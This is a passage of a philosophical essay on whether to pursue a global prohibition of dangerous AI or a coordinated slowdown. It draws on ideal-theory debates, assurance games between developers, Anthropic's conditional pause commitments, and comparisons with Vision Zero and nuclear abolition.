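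Defenders of ideals usually reply that people should get as close to the ideal as they can. Wiens answered that this is good advice only if the best reachable world resembles the ideal, which the theorem of the second best gives reason to doubt. He argued that people can't check whether it does because they can't locate the feasibility frontier that far ahead. He advised philosophers to study actual social failures instead.

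The case against treating an ideal as a destination just because it ranks first is convincing. But Wiens's test is very strict. It requires a target to lead to the *best* reachable outcome, while most governments would be satisfied with a target that led to something better than they would otherwise get. If nobody can identify the best reachable outcome, no long-term policy seems able to pass. Fixing failures one at a time wouldn't pass either, because it could leave people with an outcome that no single fix would improve, even though a better one was reachable.

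### The fallacy of approximation

Someone can accept all these warnings and still keep the ideal. Estlund agrees that piecemeal "improvements" toward an ideal may only do damage. For example, the best institutions for very impartial people might not include ways for victims of injustice to claim compensation, because these might encourage selfish thinking. But among people as they are, going without them could be a disaster.

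He compares this to surgery. A surgeon should make an incision and sew it up, but if she isn't going to sew it up, she shouldn't make the incision. She still ought to do both, and the patient's life may depend on it. Similarly, it could be true that all developers ought to stop building dangerous AI, but false that the careful ones ought to stop if the rest won't.

In a later book, also called *Utopophobia*, Estlund named the underlying mistake the *fallacy of approximation*. Hammerton and Patra explain that people commit it when they infer that, because a whole set of conditions is valuable, having more of them is always better than having fewer. In an example they adapt from Estlund, a doctor prescribes one pill for a serious heart condition and a second for the first pill's debilitating side effects. A patient who can get only one of the pills may be wrong to take it. By contrast, someone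 with a sprained ankle and dry eyes should use the ankle rub even if the pharmacy has run out of eye drops, because the two treatments work independently.

Hammerton and Patra found Estlund's account too narrow, because approximation can also fail when people have part of something good. Suppose a government adds $1,000 to the pension of anyone who pays in at least $1,000 of their own. A saver who has only $900 comes close but gets nothing from the government. If the government instead matched every dollar up to $1,000, paying in $900 would be a good decision.

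They also defend some reasoning by approximation. When people can't measure value directly, they use resemblance, which can be a good rule of thumb. Heavier pieces of gold jewellery usually sell for more, although craftsmanship affects the price too. But weight would be a poor guide to the price of a bangle that Princess Diana wore on the night she died. Relying on resemblance is therefore reasonable when the features people compare usually add value and don't interfere with one another.

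### Judging a step by where it leads

People can approach some ideals smoothly. A country may never remove every lead pipe, but each one it replaces protects the people who drink from it, whatever happens to the other pipes. A step toward an ideal is likely to be an improvement in its own right when both of these conditions hold:

1. Each part of the ideal does some good whether or not the other parts are in place.
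2. Having some of a part gives some of its benefit, with no threshold to cross first.

Some measures that would be part of a prohibition may meet both conditions. Government staff trained to recognise dangerous systems can catch some of them even if no treaty follows, and more trained staff can catch more. Halting the work of careful developers meets the first condition only if other developers don't speed up in response.

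When either condition fails, reformers can sometimes bundle the parts that interfere with one another. In the monopoly with 30 of damage per unit, the government could introduce competition and the tax on the same day, and welfare would rise from 1,200 to 1,250 without first falling. Similarly, developers could sign an agreement that takes effect only when all have signed.

If bundling is impossible, a step that makes things worse can still be worth taking, depending on where it leads. Suppose that a partial pause has a chance q of turning into a coordinated slowdown, worth 85, and otherwise stays as it is, worth 30. It beats a race with safeguards, worth 50, if

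85q + 30(1 − q) > 50,

which means that q must be more than about 36%. But a race with safeguards might also turn into a slowdown, since testing and monitoring could make an agreement easier to reach. If the chance of that is 20%, keeping the safeguards is worth 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 50 = 57, and q has to be more than 49%.

These figures are too favourable to the partial pause, because they leave out the years spent at 30. A society can recover from a period of greater injustice, but it may not recover from an AI catastrophe that happens in the meantime.

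This way of judging a step makes sense of Karnofsky's two verdicts. A popular law that the public expects to last could have a fair chance of growing into an international agreement, while executive orders that the next president will probably cancel have very little chance of doing so. It also makes disagreement about the ideal less important. If a partial pause could lead only to a prohibition, the first evaluator, who values a prohibition at 100, would need a 29% chance of success to prefer the pause to a race with safeguards worth 50. The second, who values a prohibition at 60, would need a 67% chance. If the pause could lead only to a slowdown, both would need a 36% chance.

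## What to do when others will not do their part

Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has time to do it, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write the review. If he declines, someone else will write a passable one. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made this case famous in 1986, and philosophers still disagree about whether he should accept. Suppose a good review is worth 100, a passable one 50 and no review 30.

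*Possibilists* think he should accept, because people ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action open to them over their whole lives, and the professor's best course begins with accepting. *Actualists* think he should decline, because they compare what would actually happen after each choice, and the outcome is worth 30 if he accepts and 50 if he declines. Both sides agree that he is able to write the review, but they disagree about whether a failure he could avoid, but won't, affects what he ought to do now.

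Actualism seems to let people escape duties through their own vices. The lazy professor may decline the invitation, but a conscientious colleague would have to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a much worse case, in which a murderer will kill ten people later unless he kills one now, although he could easily kill nobody. The simplest version of actualism implies that he ought to kill the one.

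Possibilists face the opposite problem, because their advice can lead to disaster. In another version of the story, a graduate student needs comments on a paper before a job interview. If the professor agrees to help and then doesn't, the student gets no job and commits suicide. Possibilists still have to say that the professor ought to agree, however terrible the result.

Possibilists usually reply that the professor has an unconditional duty to agree and write the comments, and a conditional duty to decline if he isn't going to write them. They can also accept that a friend who knows him well should tell him to decline. The philosopher Fred Feldman thought that the best advice is sometimes false. If hundreds of lives depend on a child turning right, and the child always does the opposite of what adults say, an adult should tell him to turn left. This defends possibilism as a theory of duty,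 but it gives actualists most of what they want in practice, since anyone planning around the professor should assume he won't write the comments.

### What the professor can secure

Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, but they held that the professor ought to decline and also that he ought to accept and write the review. He can't do both, but in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they answered that he can still do everything he ought to do. He ought to decline only because he wouldn't write the review if he accepted. If he did accept and write it, he would no longer have a duty to decline.

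Their answer requires rejecting a rule that many people find obvious, that anyone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. Estlund also rejects it, in the professor's case as well as that of the surgeon described earlier.

*Securitism*, which Douglas Portmore developed, is a view between actualism and possibilism. Securitists ask what the professor can make sure of now. If he would write the review after firmly resolving today to do so, he must accept, even if he is about to accept without that resolve. But if no resolution he could reasonably make today would last, he should decline. He should take his future laziness into account when he plans, just as he would somebody else's.

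Critics object that securitism still excuses some people because of their vices, and that it can require terrible acts of people whose future conduct is bad enough. They are right that a person with no power to bind himself gets a lighter duty. But securitism is a better rule for planning than simple actualism, because it requires the professor to find out whether he could bind himself before he gives up. Organisations can often bind themselves. A company that expects to be tempted by a profitable but dangerous project could give an outside body the power to stop it, and a government could write a limit into law.

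### Who a refusal excuses

Many philosophers accept that *ought implies can*, which means that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. The professor's unwillingness doesn't make him unable to write, so it doesn't excuse him. If it did, people could cancel any duty by deciding not to do it. The exceptions are people who can't bring themselves to act, such as those with the phobias discussed earlier.

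Other people have to take a person's unwillingness into account, because they usually can't change it. In one of Estlund's examples, a school requires a teenager to arrive on time. His parent protests that this is impossible, since he will preen in front of the mirror every morning whatever anyone does. The parent may well be unable to get him there on time, but the requirement applies to the boy, who could easily be on time. A neighbour who drives several children to school would still be wise to leave without him.

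A developer that says "we can't stop, because our rivals won't" makes the parent's mistake, because it can stop. Its rivals' refusal may be a good reason not to, but then the developer should say that stopping alone would do more harm than good, which other people can check.

Someone who refuses to do the best thing is not then free to do anything else. The philosopher Michael McKinsey proposed that people have a series of fallback duties. In an example that fits his view, Ben can press one of three buttons or none. The first button kills one person, the second kills two and the third kills three. If he presses the third, he fails in his duty to press none, in a second duty to press the first button instead, and in a third duty to press the second. Similarly, a developer that wrongly refuses to stop development still ought to test its systems and guard them against theft.

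### A requirement on everyone together

Estlund distinguishes two kinds of theory. *Aspirational* theory sets out what people should do, whether or not they will. *Concessive* theory sets out what should be done given some of their failings. Theorists can alternate between the two. For example, if everybody behaved well, there might be no need for prisons. Once theorists concede that some people will commit crimes, they can ask what a decent prison would be like, with guards who treat prisoners fairly. If they also concede that some guards won't, they need further rules for those guards.

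Theorists can't concede everything, because they would have nothing left to recommend. Estlund also sees no general reason to expect that people are more likely to meet a concessive standard than an aspirational one. For example, a developer that refuses to stop may also refuse to let inspectors in. People in policy debates often assume instead that a more modest goal must be more realistic.

In the earlier example, it can be true both that all ten developers ought to stop (an aspirational claim) and that each ought to carry on with safeguards because the others will not stop (a concessive claim).

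No single developer can meet the requirement that all ten stop, since none of them controls the other nine. Estlund holds that the requirement applies to everyone together. He compares it to a rule against nepotism in government hiring. Nobody can get every official to obey that rule, but nobody is required to. All the officials are required to refrain from favouring their relatives, which each of them can do.

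Sometimes one member of a group can't do anything useful, or anything at all, without the others. One person can sing her own note but can't sing a chord. A builder can't nail boards to the frame of a house if nobody has put up the frame. Stopping work on dangerous AI is more like avoiding nepotism, because a developer can do it alone, though it may not help.

It is still odd for a requirement to apply to "everyone together", because the ten developers don't form a single organisation that anyone could blame. In his later book, Estlund described a patient who needs one doctor to operate and another to stitch the wound. An operation without stitches would be worse than none. Both doctors go golfing, and neither would have turned up even if the other had. Each can truthfully say that going to the hospital alone would only have harmed the patient. Estlund argued that a requirement can apply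 to several people jointly even if they don't form an agent. That explains what has gone wrong, but it doesn't identify whom the patient's family should hold responsible.

Part of the answer lies in the doctors' attitudes. Each was unwilling to operate or stitch even with the other's help, and each is individually at fault for that. If one had been willing, had told the other so, and had stayed away only after getting no reply, she would bear little blame. Similarly, a developer that can't achieve a joint stop can still be ready to join one and make sure the others know it.

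### How much assurance is enough

Suppose there are only two developers, and both judge outcomes impartially, caring about how the world goes and not about their own profits. On the first evaluator's scale, a prohibition that holds is worth 100, a partial pause 30 and a race with safeguards 50. With two developers, these become:

| | The other stops | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| This developer stops | 100 | 30 |
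| This developer races | 30 | 50 |

If *p* is the probability that the other developer stops, the expected values are:

Stop: 100p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 70p

Race: 30p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 20p

Stopping is better if 90p > 20, which means that *p* must be more than 2/9, or about 22%.

Now suppose the first developer sees a 40% chance that the other will stop, and the second sees a 10% chance. The first expects 58 from stopping and 42 from racing, so it stops. The second expects 37 from stopping and 48 from racing, so it races. The result is worth 30, the lowest value in the table, although the developers rank every outcome identically and both reasoned correctly from their beliefs. They would have got 50 if both had been as pessimistic as the second developer, and 100 if both had been as hopeful as the first.

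The threshold is low partly because racing is also risky. If the other developer stops, a developer that races wastes the other's sacrifice. Declining carries no such risk for Professor Procrastinate, since it is worth 50 however likely he was to finish the review. He should accept only if his chance of finishing is more than 2/7 (about 29%).

The threshold depends heavily on the value of stopping alone. If a lone stop were worth 45, perhaps because the developer that continued had been copying the one that stopped, the threshold would fall to about 8%. If it were worth only 10, the threshold would rise to about 31%. So two developers with the same beliefs about each other might also act differently because they disagree about what a partial pause would do.

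More developers make the problem harder. Suppose a developer has nine rivals, and the values in the table depend on whether all nine stop. The chance that all nine stop must still exceed 22%, but if they decide independently and are equally likely to stop, each must be about 85% likely to do so.

The developers may keep racing even after they learn that they share a ranking. The second might know that the first wants a joint stop but still expect it to race, because the first doubts that the second would stop. The first might have the same worry about the second, and every month of racing would then seem to confirm both worries.

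*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, a July 2026 Axios report, describes AI companies as agreeing that a slowdown may soon be necessary, though none can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would rather both stop than both race. The two developers above are instead in what game theorists call an *assurance game*, in which each wants to stop if the other will.

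Self-interest can turn the first situation into the second. Suppose a developer gains an extra *g* points if it races while the other stops, because it then has the market to itself. Racing is now worth 30 + *g* when the other stops. If *g* is 40, the developer prefers to stop only if the chance that the other will stop is above 40%. If *g* is more than 70, it will race even if it is certain that the other has stopped, so only a penalty or a payment, not assurance, would change its choice.

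### Making a joint stop more likely

A joint stop is the best thing the two developers can do together, and on Estlund's view they may be required to do it. That gives the second developer no reason to stop today, as long as it thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will stop and can't change that chance. But if it could raise the chance to 30%, stopping would be worth 51 and racing 44. The joint stop is then a reason to spend money on inspectors, talks with rivals or anything else that makes each side more confident that the other will stop.

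Inspections needn't be perfect. Suppose the second developer hears that its rival has stopped, but still thinks there is only a 10% chance that this is true. Inspectors visit the rival. They never accuse a developer that has really stopped, and they catch 90% of those that are secretly racing. If the rival passes, the chance that it has stopped rises to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 53%,

which is well above 22%. Even inspectors who caught only two-thirds of secret racers would be good enough. Inspectors would have to be better than this if the second developer had something to gain by racing, or if it thought a lone stop would be a disaster.

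With good inspections, a developer can also promise to stop if the other verifiably does, which removes the risk of stopping alone. If there is a 10% chance that the other will stop, the conditional promise is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 55, compared with 48 for racing regardless and 37 for stopping regardless. The more hopeful developer, who puts the chance at 40%, gains too, since the conditional promise is worth 70 and stopping regardless is worth 58.

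Two such promises may still achieve nothing. If each developer says "I will stop if you do", both can keep their word while never stopping. Someone has to go first, or they need a trigger that applies to both at once, such as a date or a number of signatures. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 proposal, suggests surveying employees of the leading laboratories on whether they would sign a pledge to stop advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees from each laboratory signed. Signers risk little until enough others have signed, so nobody has to walk out alone. Choosing *N* is hard because a small number is easier to reach, but the laboratories might carry on without the people who left.

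### A promise that depends on competitors

Anthropic has made a conditional commitment, though more as a forecast of its own behaviour than as a promise. In a June 2026 post, part of which Slashdot reproduced, the company wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, once there were systems for checking.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, contains firmer commitments. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations:

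- *It is clearly ahead.* If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- *All its competitors are careful.* If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

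Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. In cases that neither promise covers, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing. Yet the assurance problem is most severe in a close race, and a single careless competitor is enough to release the company from the second promise.

Requiring strong evidence looks very cautious compared with a threshold of 22%. It looks more reasonable if there are many competitors, since each of nine independent rivals had to be about 85% likely to stop. Still, the company benefits commercially from a demanding condition and decides for itself whether the condition holds. It can also change the policy with its board's approval.

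In February, Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive".

The assurance calculation partly supports both the commenter and the company's case against pausing alone. If rivals believed the company's promise to stop regardless of what they did, their estimate of *p* would rise almost to 100%, and impartial rivals would stop too. A conditional promise gives them less to rely on. But rivals who stood to gain enough from having the market to themselves would race anyway, and the company would then bring about the partial pause, worth 30, by keeping its unconditional promise.

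A conditional promise can reassure people only if outsiders can tell whether its condition has been met. Independent evaluators inside each company could help with this. The Business Times reported in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* that when Anthropic's chief executive proposed slower development in September 2026 and offered to admit such evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive quickly matched the offer.

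## Choosing and declaring a goal that will probably not be reached

A foundation with money for one AI campaign could ask governments for a global prohibition of dangerous AI or for a coordinated slowdown. It could follow Gilabert's advice and compare the odds of each instead of labelling them feasible or infeasible.

### Putting odds on two campaigns

The odds below are invented, and the values are the first evaluator's.

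| Outcome | Value | Campaign for prohibition | Campaign for slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global prohibition | 100 | 5% | – |
| Coordinated slowdown | 85 | – | 25% |
| Race with safeguards | 50 | – | 45% |
| Partial pause | 30 | 47.5% | – |
| Unchecked race | 10 | 47.5% | 30% |
| Expected value | | 24 | 46.75 |

The campaign for a slowdown is worth almost twice as much, even though the evaluator likes a prohibition best. When the prohibition campaign fails, the result is worth 20 on average, so with a chance of success *p* it matches the slowdown campaign if

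100p + 20(1 − p) = 46.75,

which makes *p* about 33%.

The second evaluator, who values a prohibition at 60 instead of 100, values the prohibition campaign at 22. At odds this low, how the two evaluators rank the top outcomes hardly affects which campaign they choose. They are 40 points apart on the prohibition but only 2 points apart on the campaign for it, and both would fund the slowdown campaign.

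What happens after a campaign fails matters much more. A failed slowdown campaign is worth 34 on average, because it often ends in a race with safeguards, while a failed prohibition campaign is worth only 20. The foundation would therefore learn more from studying these outcomes than from refining its description of the best world.

Someone who expects humanity to die out under every outcome except the prohibition would choose differently. They would score the other four outcomes at roughly zero, so the prohibition campaign would be worth 5 and the slowdown campaign nothing. Some of the strongest supporters of a prohibition hold a view like this. They disagree with the foundation mainly about how good a slowdown would be, and arguing about the merits of a prohibition will not settle that.

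### When a failed campaign changes what others accept

The table assumes that asking for a prohibition never leads to a slowdown. Campaigners who use a prohibition as a public demand hope that it will. If a share *s* of failed prohibition campaigns end in the coordinated slowdown, the two campaigns tie when

0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × [85s + 20(1 − s)] = 46.75,

which gives an *s* of about 37%. The dispute over ambitious demands is largely about whether the real share is above or below a figure like this.

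That figure is high, because counting the campaigns that succeed, the prohibition campaign would have to produce a slowdown 35% of the time, while a campaign that asks directly for a slowdown produces one only 25% of the time. But if the other failures were less bad, worth 34 on average like those of the slowdown campaign, *s* would need to be only about 20%.

A funder may instead be adding a campaign for prohibition to an existing campaign for a slowdown. The choice then depends on how the new campaign affects the old one. Expected value rises by about half a point for each percentage point that the new campaign adds to the chance of a slowdown, and falls by the same amount for each point that it removes by provoking a backlash.

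### Four objections to utopian goals

In *Utopian Goals*, Edvardsson Björnberg (2008) tentatively defended setting utopian goals. She offered counter-arguments to four objections: that such goals are too imprecise, too far-reaching to guide action effectively, counterproductive, and morally objectionable.

The objections make most sense against an account of what goals are for. Edvardsson and Hansson had offered one in *When is a goal rational?* (2005). People usually set a goal because they want to reach it and think that setting it will help, so a goal is rational to the extent that it does help. Four properties contribute to this:

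- *Precision.* The goal shows people which way to go, how far, and by when.
- *Evaluability.* People can find out how close they have come.
- *Approachability.* People can get nearer to the goal, even if they never reach it.
- *Motivation.* The goal makes people want to act.

These properties can conflict, since a goal precise enough to plan by may not inspire anyone. In *What Relations Can Hold among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?* (2009), Edvardsson Björnberg recommended combining a visionary goal with precise sub-goals, but also showed how sub-goals can go wrong. A police department that wants to solve more violent crimes might aim to raise the percentage of sex crimes it solves, and do so by striking unsolved cases off its list after three weeks. Supporters of a prohibition would make a similar mistake if they measured progress by the number of countries that had signed a treaty, when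 none of those countries had any developers.

Sub-goals answer much of the first objection. A goal of no road deaths specifies a direction and an end point, and a government can add dated, numerical targets for the next ten years. The reply to the second objection is that people can make progress toward equality or freedom without ever fully achieving either. Whether utopian goals are counterproductive depends on how people respond to them, which researchers can study.

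One moral objection is that a government that promises what it can't deliver may mislead people. Another is that it may spend money that would do more good elsewhere. In 1999 the Norwegian economist Rune Elvik warned that eliminating traffic deaths could be so expensive that total deaths would rise. His calculation relied on a link between national income and mortality, and critics replied that nobody understands this link well enough to convert lost income into lost lives. Supporters of a zero target argue that any higher target implies that some deaths are acceptable. That may be a good reason to declare zero the goal, but a government with a limited budget still has to compare the costs of different measures.

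By these criteria, a prohibition of dangerous AI is a weaker goal than an end to road deaths, even if both are equally unlikely to be reached. Its precision depends on how people define "dangerous", and it may not be approachable, because stopping only some developers could leave the world worse off than stopping none.

In *Setting and Revising Goals* (2016), Edvardsson Björnberg argued that people have a reason to reconsider a goal when they come to believe it is unachievable or no longer desirable, but that they should also weigh practical, moral and symbolic factors. In *Cautious utopias* (2015), Baard and Edvardsson Björnberg proposed "cautiously utopian" goals, which people believe they can achieve without being certain, and which they are ready to adjust. A prohibition with a 5% chance of success would not qualify, because its supporters would expect to fail.

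### Sweden's goal of no road deaths

In 1997 the Swedish parliament unanimously adopted Vision Zero, the long-term goal that road traffic should cause no deaths or serious injuries. It set no date for reaching zero. Officials had previously blamed road users for up to 95% of crashes and tried to improve their behaviour. Vision Zero was based on the assumption that people would always make mistakes, and it gave the designers of roads and vehicles the ultimate responsibility for making those mistakes survivable.

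This changed which measures looked attractive. Roundabouts tend to produce more crashes than traffic lights but fewer deaths, because drivers go through them more slowly. A government that switched from trying to prevent crashes to trying to prevent deaths would therefore replace traffic lights with roundabouts. Engineers also looked for devices that worked without persuading anyone to be careful. In a study of 3,000 Swedish drivers, 82% wore seat belts in cars without a reminder and 99% in cars with one.

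Sweden had 541 road deaths in 1997. According to Smart City Sweden, a government-backed platform that promotes Swedish environmental technology, the number fell below 200 for the first time in 2021. The European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025* reports a preliminary rate for Sweden of 20 deaths per million people, the lowest in the EU. That rate amounts to a little over 200 deaths.

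But Swedish roads were becoming safer long before 1997. Deaths peaked at 1,313 a year in the mid-1960s, according to the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body. They fell by an average of about 2.8% a year in the three decades before Vision Zero and about 3.3% a year from 1997 to 2025. The difference is small, and most of the fall since 1997 came before 2010.

Other countries provide a rough comparison. Between 1997 and 2019, road deaths fell by 59% in Sweden. They fell by 51% in Great Britain, which had numerical targets but no national goal of zero, and by 69% in Spain, which had no such goal in 1997. Spain started with a much higher death rate, so it had more easy improvements left to make. Norway adopted its own version of Vision Zero soon after Sweden. *Explaining the decline in fatal and serious injuries in Norway 2000-2019* (Elvik and Høye, 2022) reports that road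 deaths there fell by 68.6% between 2000 and 2019.

In *Does empirical evidence support the effectiveness of the Safe System approach*, Elvik and Nævestad examined whether the policy caused any of this improvement by comparing Norwegian data with the predictions of the theory behind it. They acknowledged that their statistical models could not prove cause and effect, but thought it highly likely that the Safe System approach, the family of policies that includes Vision Zero, had made Norwegian roads safer than they would otherwise have been.

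Sweden's record is evidence against the fear that failure makes people give up. The government wanted to cut road deaths to 270 by 2007, but 471 people died that year. Belin, who wrote a doctoral thesis on Vision Zero, found that the targets Sweden adopted in 1996 and 1998 were more or less unrealistic given the historical trend. Sweden nevertheless kept the goal and set a new interim target of at most 220 deaths in 2020, which it met.

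American cities have done much worse. *U.S. Vision Zero Cities* (Ferenchak, 2023) studied 18 cities that pledged early to eliminate traffic deaths, using data from 2007 to 2019. Only two had a statistically significant fall in fatal crashes after their pledge. Many cities had promised to reach zero within 5 to 15 years. Los Angeles set a 2025 deadline but averaged about 310 traffic deaths a year from 2018 to 2022, up from about 250 a decade earlier.

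Pledges could still have helped if deaths would otherwise have risen faster. Among the country's 100 largest cities, the death rate rose by 15% in the 17 early Vision Zero cities and by 40% in the other 83 between 2008–2012 and 2018–2022. But many of the pledging cities were richer or more densely populated, which tends to make roads safer. After adjustment for income, density and car commuting, the remaining difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

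The evidence for numerical targets is somewhat better than the evidence for a goal of zero. In Norway in the 1980s, the counties with highly ambitious numerical targets made the most progress on road safety, and a comparison of 14 countries found that road deaths generally fell after governments adopted targets. But the targets may not have caused these improvements, because governments that set ambitious targets may already have cared more about road safety.

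Vision Zero shows that a country can keep an unreachable goal for decades without obvious harm, and the goal probably did some good where governments also redesigned roads. Its record is less encouraging for supporters of an AI prohibition. Each road death that Sweden prevents is a gain whatever happens on other roads, and a single parliament controls most of the measures. Neither is true of stopping AI developers in several rival countries.

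### A world without nuclear weapons

Nuclear abolition is a closer comparison, because it requires rival governments to give up something that each fears the others will keep. In January 2007 George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn, who had all held senior posts in American foreign or defence policy, called for a world free of nuclear weapons in the *Wall Street Journal*. They proposed immediate steps, including making deep cuts in arsenals, lengthening warning times before a launch, ratifying the treaty banning nuclear tests, and ending the production of material for bombs.

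They argued that other countries would not see the steps as fair or urgent without the goal, and that nobody would think the goal realistic without the steps. A year later they compared abolition to the top of a tall mountain, hidden from where people now stood. They wanted governments to climb to higher ground from which the top would be easier to see. They thought each step would make the world safer even if nobody ever reached the top, so this climb would be less risky than the descents that worried Gaus.

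Thomas Schelling, who had won the Nobel prize in economics for work on conflict and cooperation, objected in a 2009 essay in *Daedalus* that hardly anyone had asked what a world without nuclear weapons would be like. Governments would still know how to build them. Schelling expected a dozen or so countries to keep plans for rebuilding their weapons at short notice and for striking the facilities of any rival that started first. In a crisis, each would fear that a rival would rearm first. He concluded that every crisis would be a nuclear crisis and that any war could become a nuclear war.

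Schelling's objection is about whether abolition is desirable, so it would apply even if every government agreed to disarm tomorrow. The writer Jonathan Schell had given one possible answer in the 1980s, arguing that the ability to rebuild could deter an attack because an aggressor would know that its victim could soon have weapons too. Governments would also have more time to correct a false alarm if rearming took weeks than they do when missiles are ready to launch within minutes. It is hard to say who is right, because such a world has never existed.

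A prohibition of dangerous AI raises the same worry. If countries kept their chips and engineers, each might prepare to restart development the moment it suspected a rival of doing so. An evaluator who gave the prohibition 100 points assuming it would be calm should give a tense version fewer.

The campaign had some early success. President Barack Obama endorsed the goal in Prague in April 2009, adding that it might not be reached in his lifetime. A year later the United States and Russia signed New START, which limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. But the two countries had negotiated such treaties for decades without promising abolition, so it is unclear how much the goal contributed.

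By 2026 most of the proposed steps had stalled or been reversed. The United States had never ratified the test ban, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, which left the two largest arsenals under no treaty limits. China had expanded its arsenal to about 600 warheads by the start of 2025. The world total had fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 26,000 in 2007 and 12,200 in 2025, but most of that fall came before the 2007 article, and much of the rest came from dismantling weapons that were already retired.

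In 2017, 122 countries without nuclear weapons tried a more direct route by voting to adopt a treaty that bans the weapons completely. It came into force in 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined so far. Supporters hope it will gradually make the weapons less acceptable.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the wider rivalry between the great powers explain most of these setbacks, so it would be unfair to blame the goal. Still, prominent support for abolition, including from an American president, did not secure even the modest steps. That should lower our estimate of how often a failed campaign for prohibition will still produce a coordinated slowdown.

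### Experiments on very hard goals

National policies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of an unreachable goal, so controlled experiments are useful. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed decades of these experiments and found that people given specific, difficult goals usually do better than people told to do their best. The effect depends on whether people are committed to the goal and able to reach it.

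The effect of a hard goal depends heavily on people's commitment to it. In 1984 Miriam Erez and Isaac Zidon gave 140 technicians and engineers a simple task with increasingly hard goals. Harder goals improved performance until people rejected them, after which harder goals made it worse. A government that sincerely adopts an ambitious prohibition might therefore try harder than it would for a modest goal, while one that signs under pressure might do less.

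A *stretch goal* is one that seems impossible with a company's present abilities. Michael Shayne Gary and colleagues (2017) asked people to run a simulated company with either moderate or stretch goals. A few of those with stretch goals did extremely well, but many others abandoned theirs for a lower one or just tried to avoid bankruptcy. On average, stretch goals did not improve results, but they made them more varied.

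Whether that variation is acceptable depends on the consequences of failure. A foundation that funds twenty campaigns could accept the failures for the sake of a few great successes. A government gets fewer attempts, and a failed AI policy may do irreversible damage.

People are also tempted to cheat when they miss a goal. In an experiment by Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma (2004), people made words out of jumbled letters and reported their own scores. Those who had missed a specific goal were more likely to exaggerate than those who had tried to do their best, particularly if they had only just missed. An AI developer under strict limits may similarly be tempted to report falsely that a model falls just below them. Anthropic's old promise to pause created a similar temptation.

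All of these experiments gave goals to the people who had to carry them out. A campaign for prohibition makes a demand of legislators and companies that don't share its goal, so its success depends less on motivation than on how they respond.

### Whether radical demands help moderate ones

Sociologists use the term *radical flank effect* for the influence of a movement's radicals on the success of its moderates. Radicals may help the moderates by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by making the whole movement look extreme.

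In the best-known experiment on large demands, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to work as unpaid counsellors to young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years. Everyone refused. In the same conversation, the researchers then asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and half agreed. Among students who heard only the smaller request, 17% agreed.

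The advantage of making a larger request first disappeared in a further experiment when a different person made the second request. Cialdini and colleagues thought people agree because the requester seems to have made a concession and they feel they should make one too. If so, a campaign that retreats from a prohibition to a slowdown might gain from its opening demand, but a separate group that had wanted a slowdown all along would not. Refusing a stranger on a campus also has much smaller consequences than refusing or accepting a law that could reshape an industry.

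Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) studied the effect between separate groups. In two online experiments, 2,772 people read about the animal rights or climate movement. Some descriptions included a radical group alongside a moderate one. Including the radical group increased support for the moderate one, because the moderates seemed less extreme by contrast.

However, radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced the effect. A more radical agenda alone did not help the moderates. This is the most relevant result for a peaceful campaign for prohibition, and it suggests that demanding prohibition would by itself do little for people who want a slowdown. It also gives them little reason to fear being associated with that demand.

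Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway, the M25, for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group that missed the news, so other events might explain part of the rise. However, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found that extreme protests, such as blocking highways, reduced support for the movement behind them.

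These studies measure what people think of an organisation, which is weak evidence of what a government would do. They give little reason to believe that 37% of failed campaigns for a prohibition would end in a coordinated slowdown. But they make it plausible that an ambitious campaign could slightly improve the chances of a moderate one already under way, and that may be enough to justify the ambitious campaign if it is cheap.

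The evidence for AI is only anecdotal. After protesters marched on AI companies in 2026 to demand a conditional pause, Anthropic and OpenAI both published statements in which they took the idea of a coordinated slowdown seriously. One of the organisers believed that the protest had been instrumental in OpenAI's statement, but kept the reasons private. The companies had other motives for writing about a slowdown, including rapid progress in their own systems, so the timing is weak evidence that the protest prompted the statements.

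### Whether to say what one really wants

People who rank a prohibition first but campaign for something else have to decide how openly to say so. In a 2023 post, Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author named only as Gabe accused many people in AI safety of hiding their views. They had talked to people who wanted work on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match humans at most tasks) to stop, but who thought this infeasible and so argued publicly for milder measures. These people feared that an extreme proposal would damage their credibility on the feasible ones. They avoided outright lies but gave others the wrong impression of their views.

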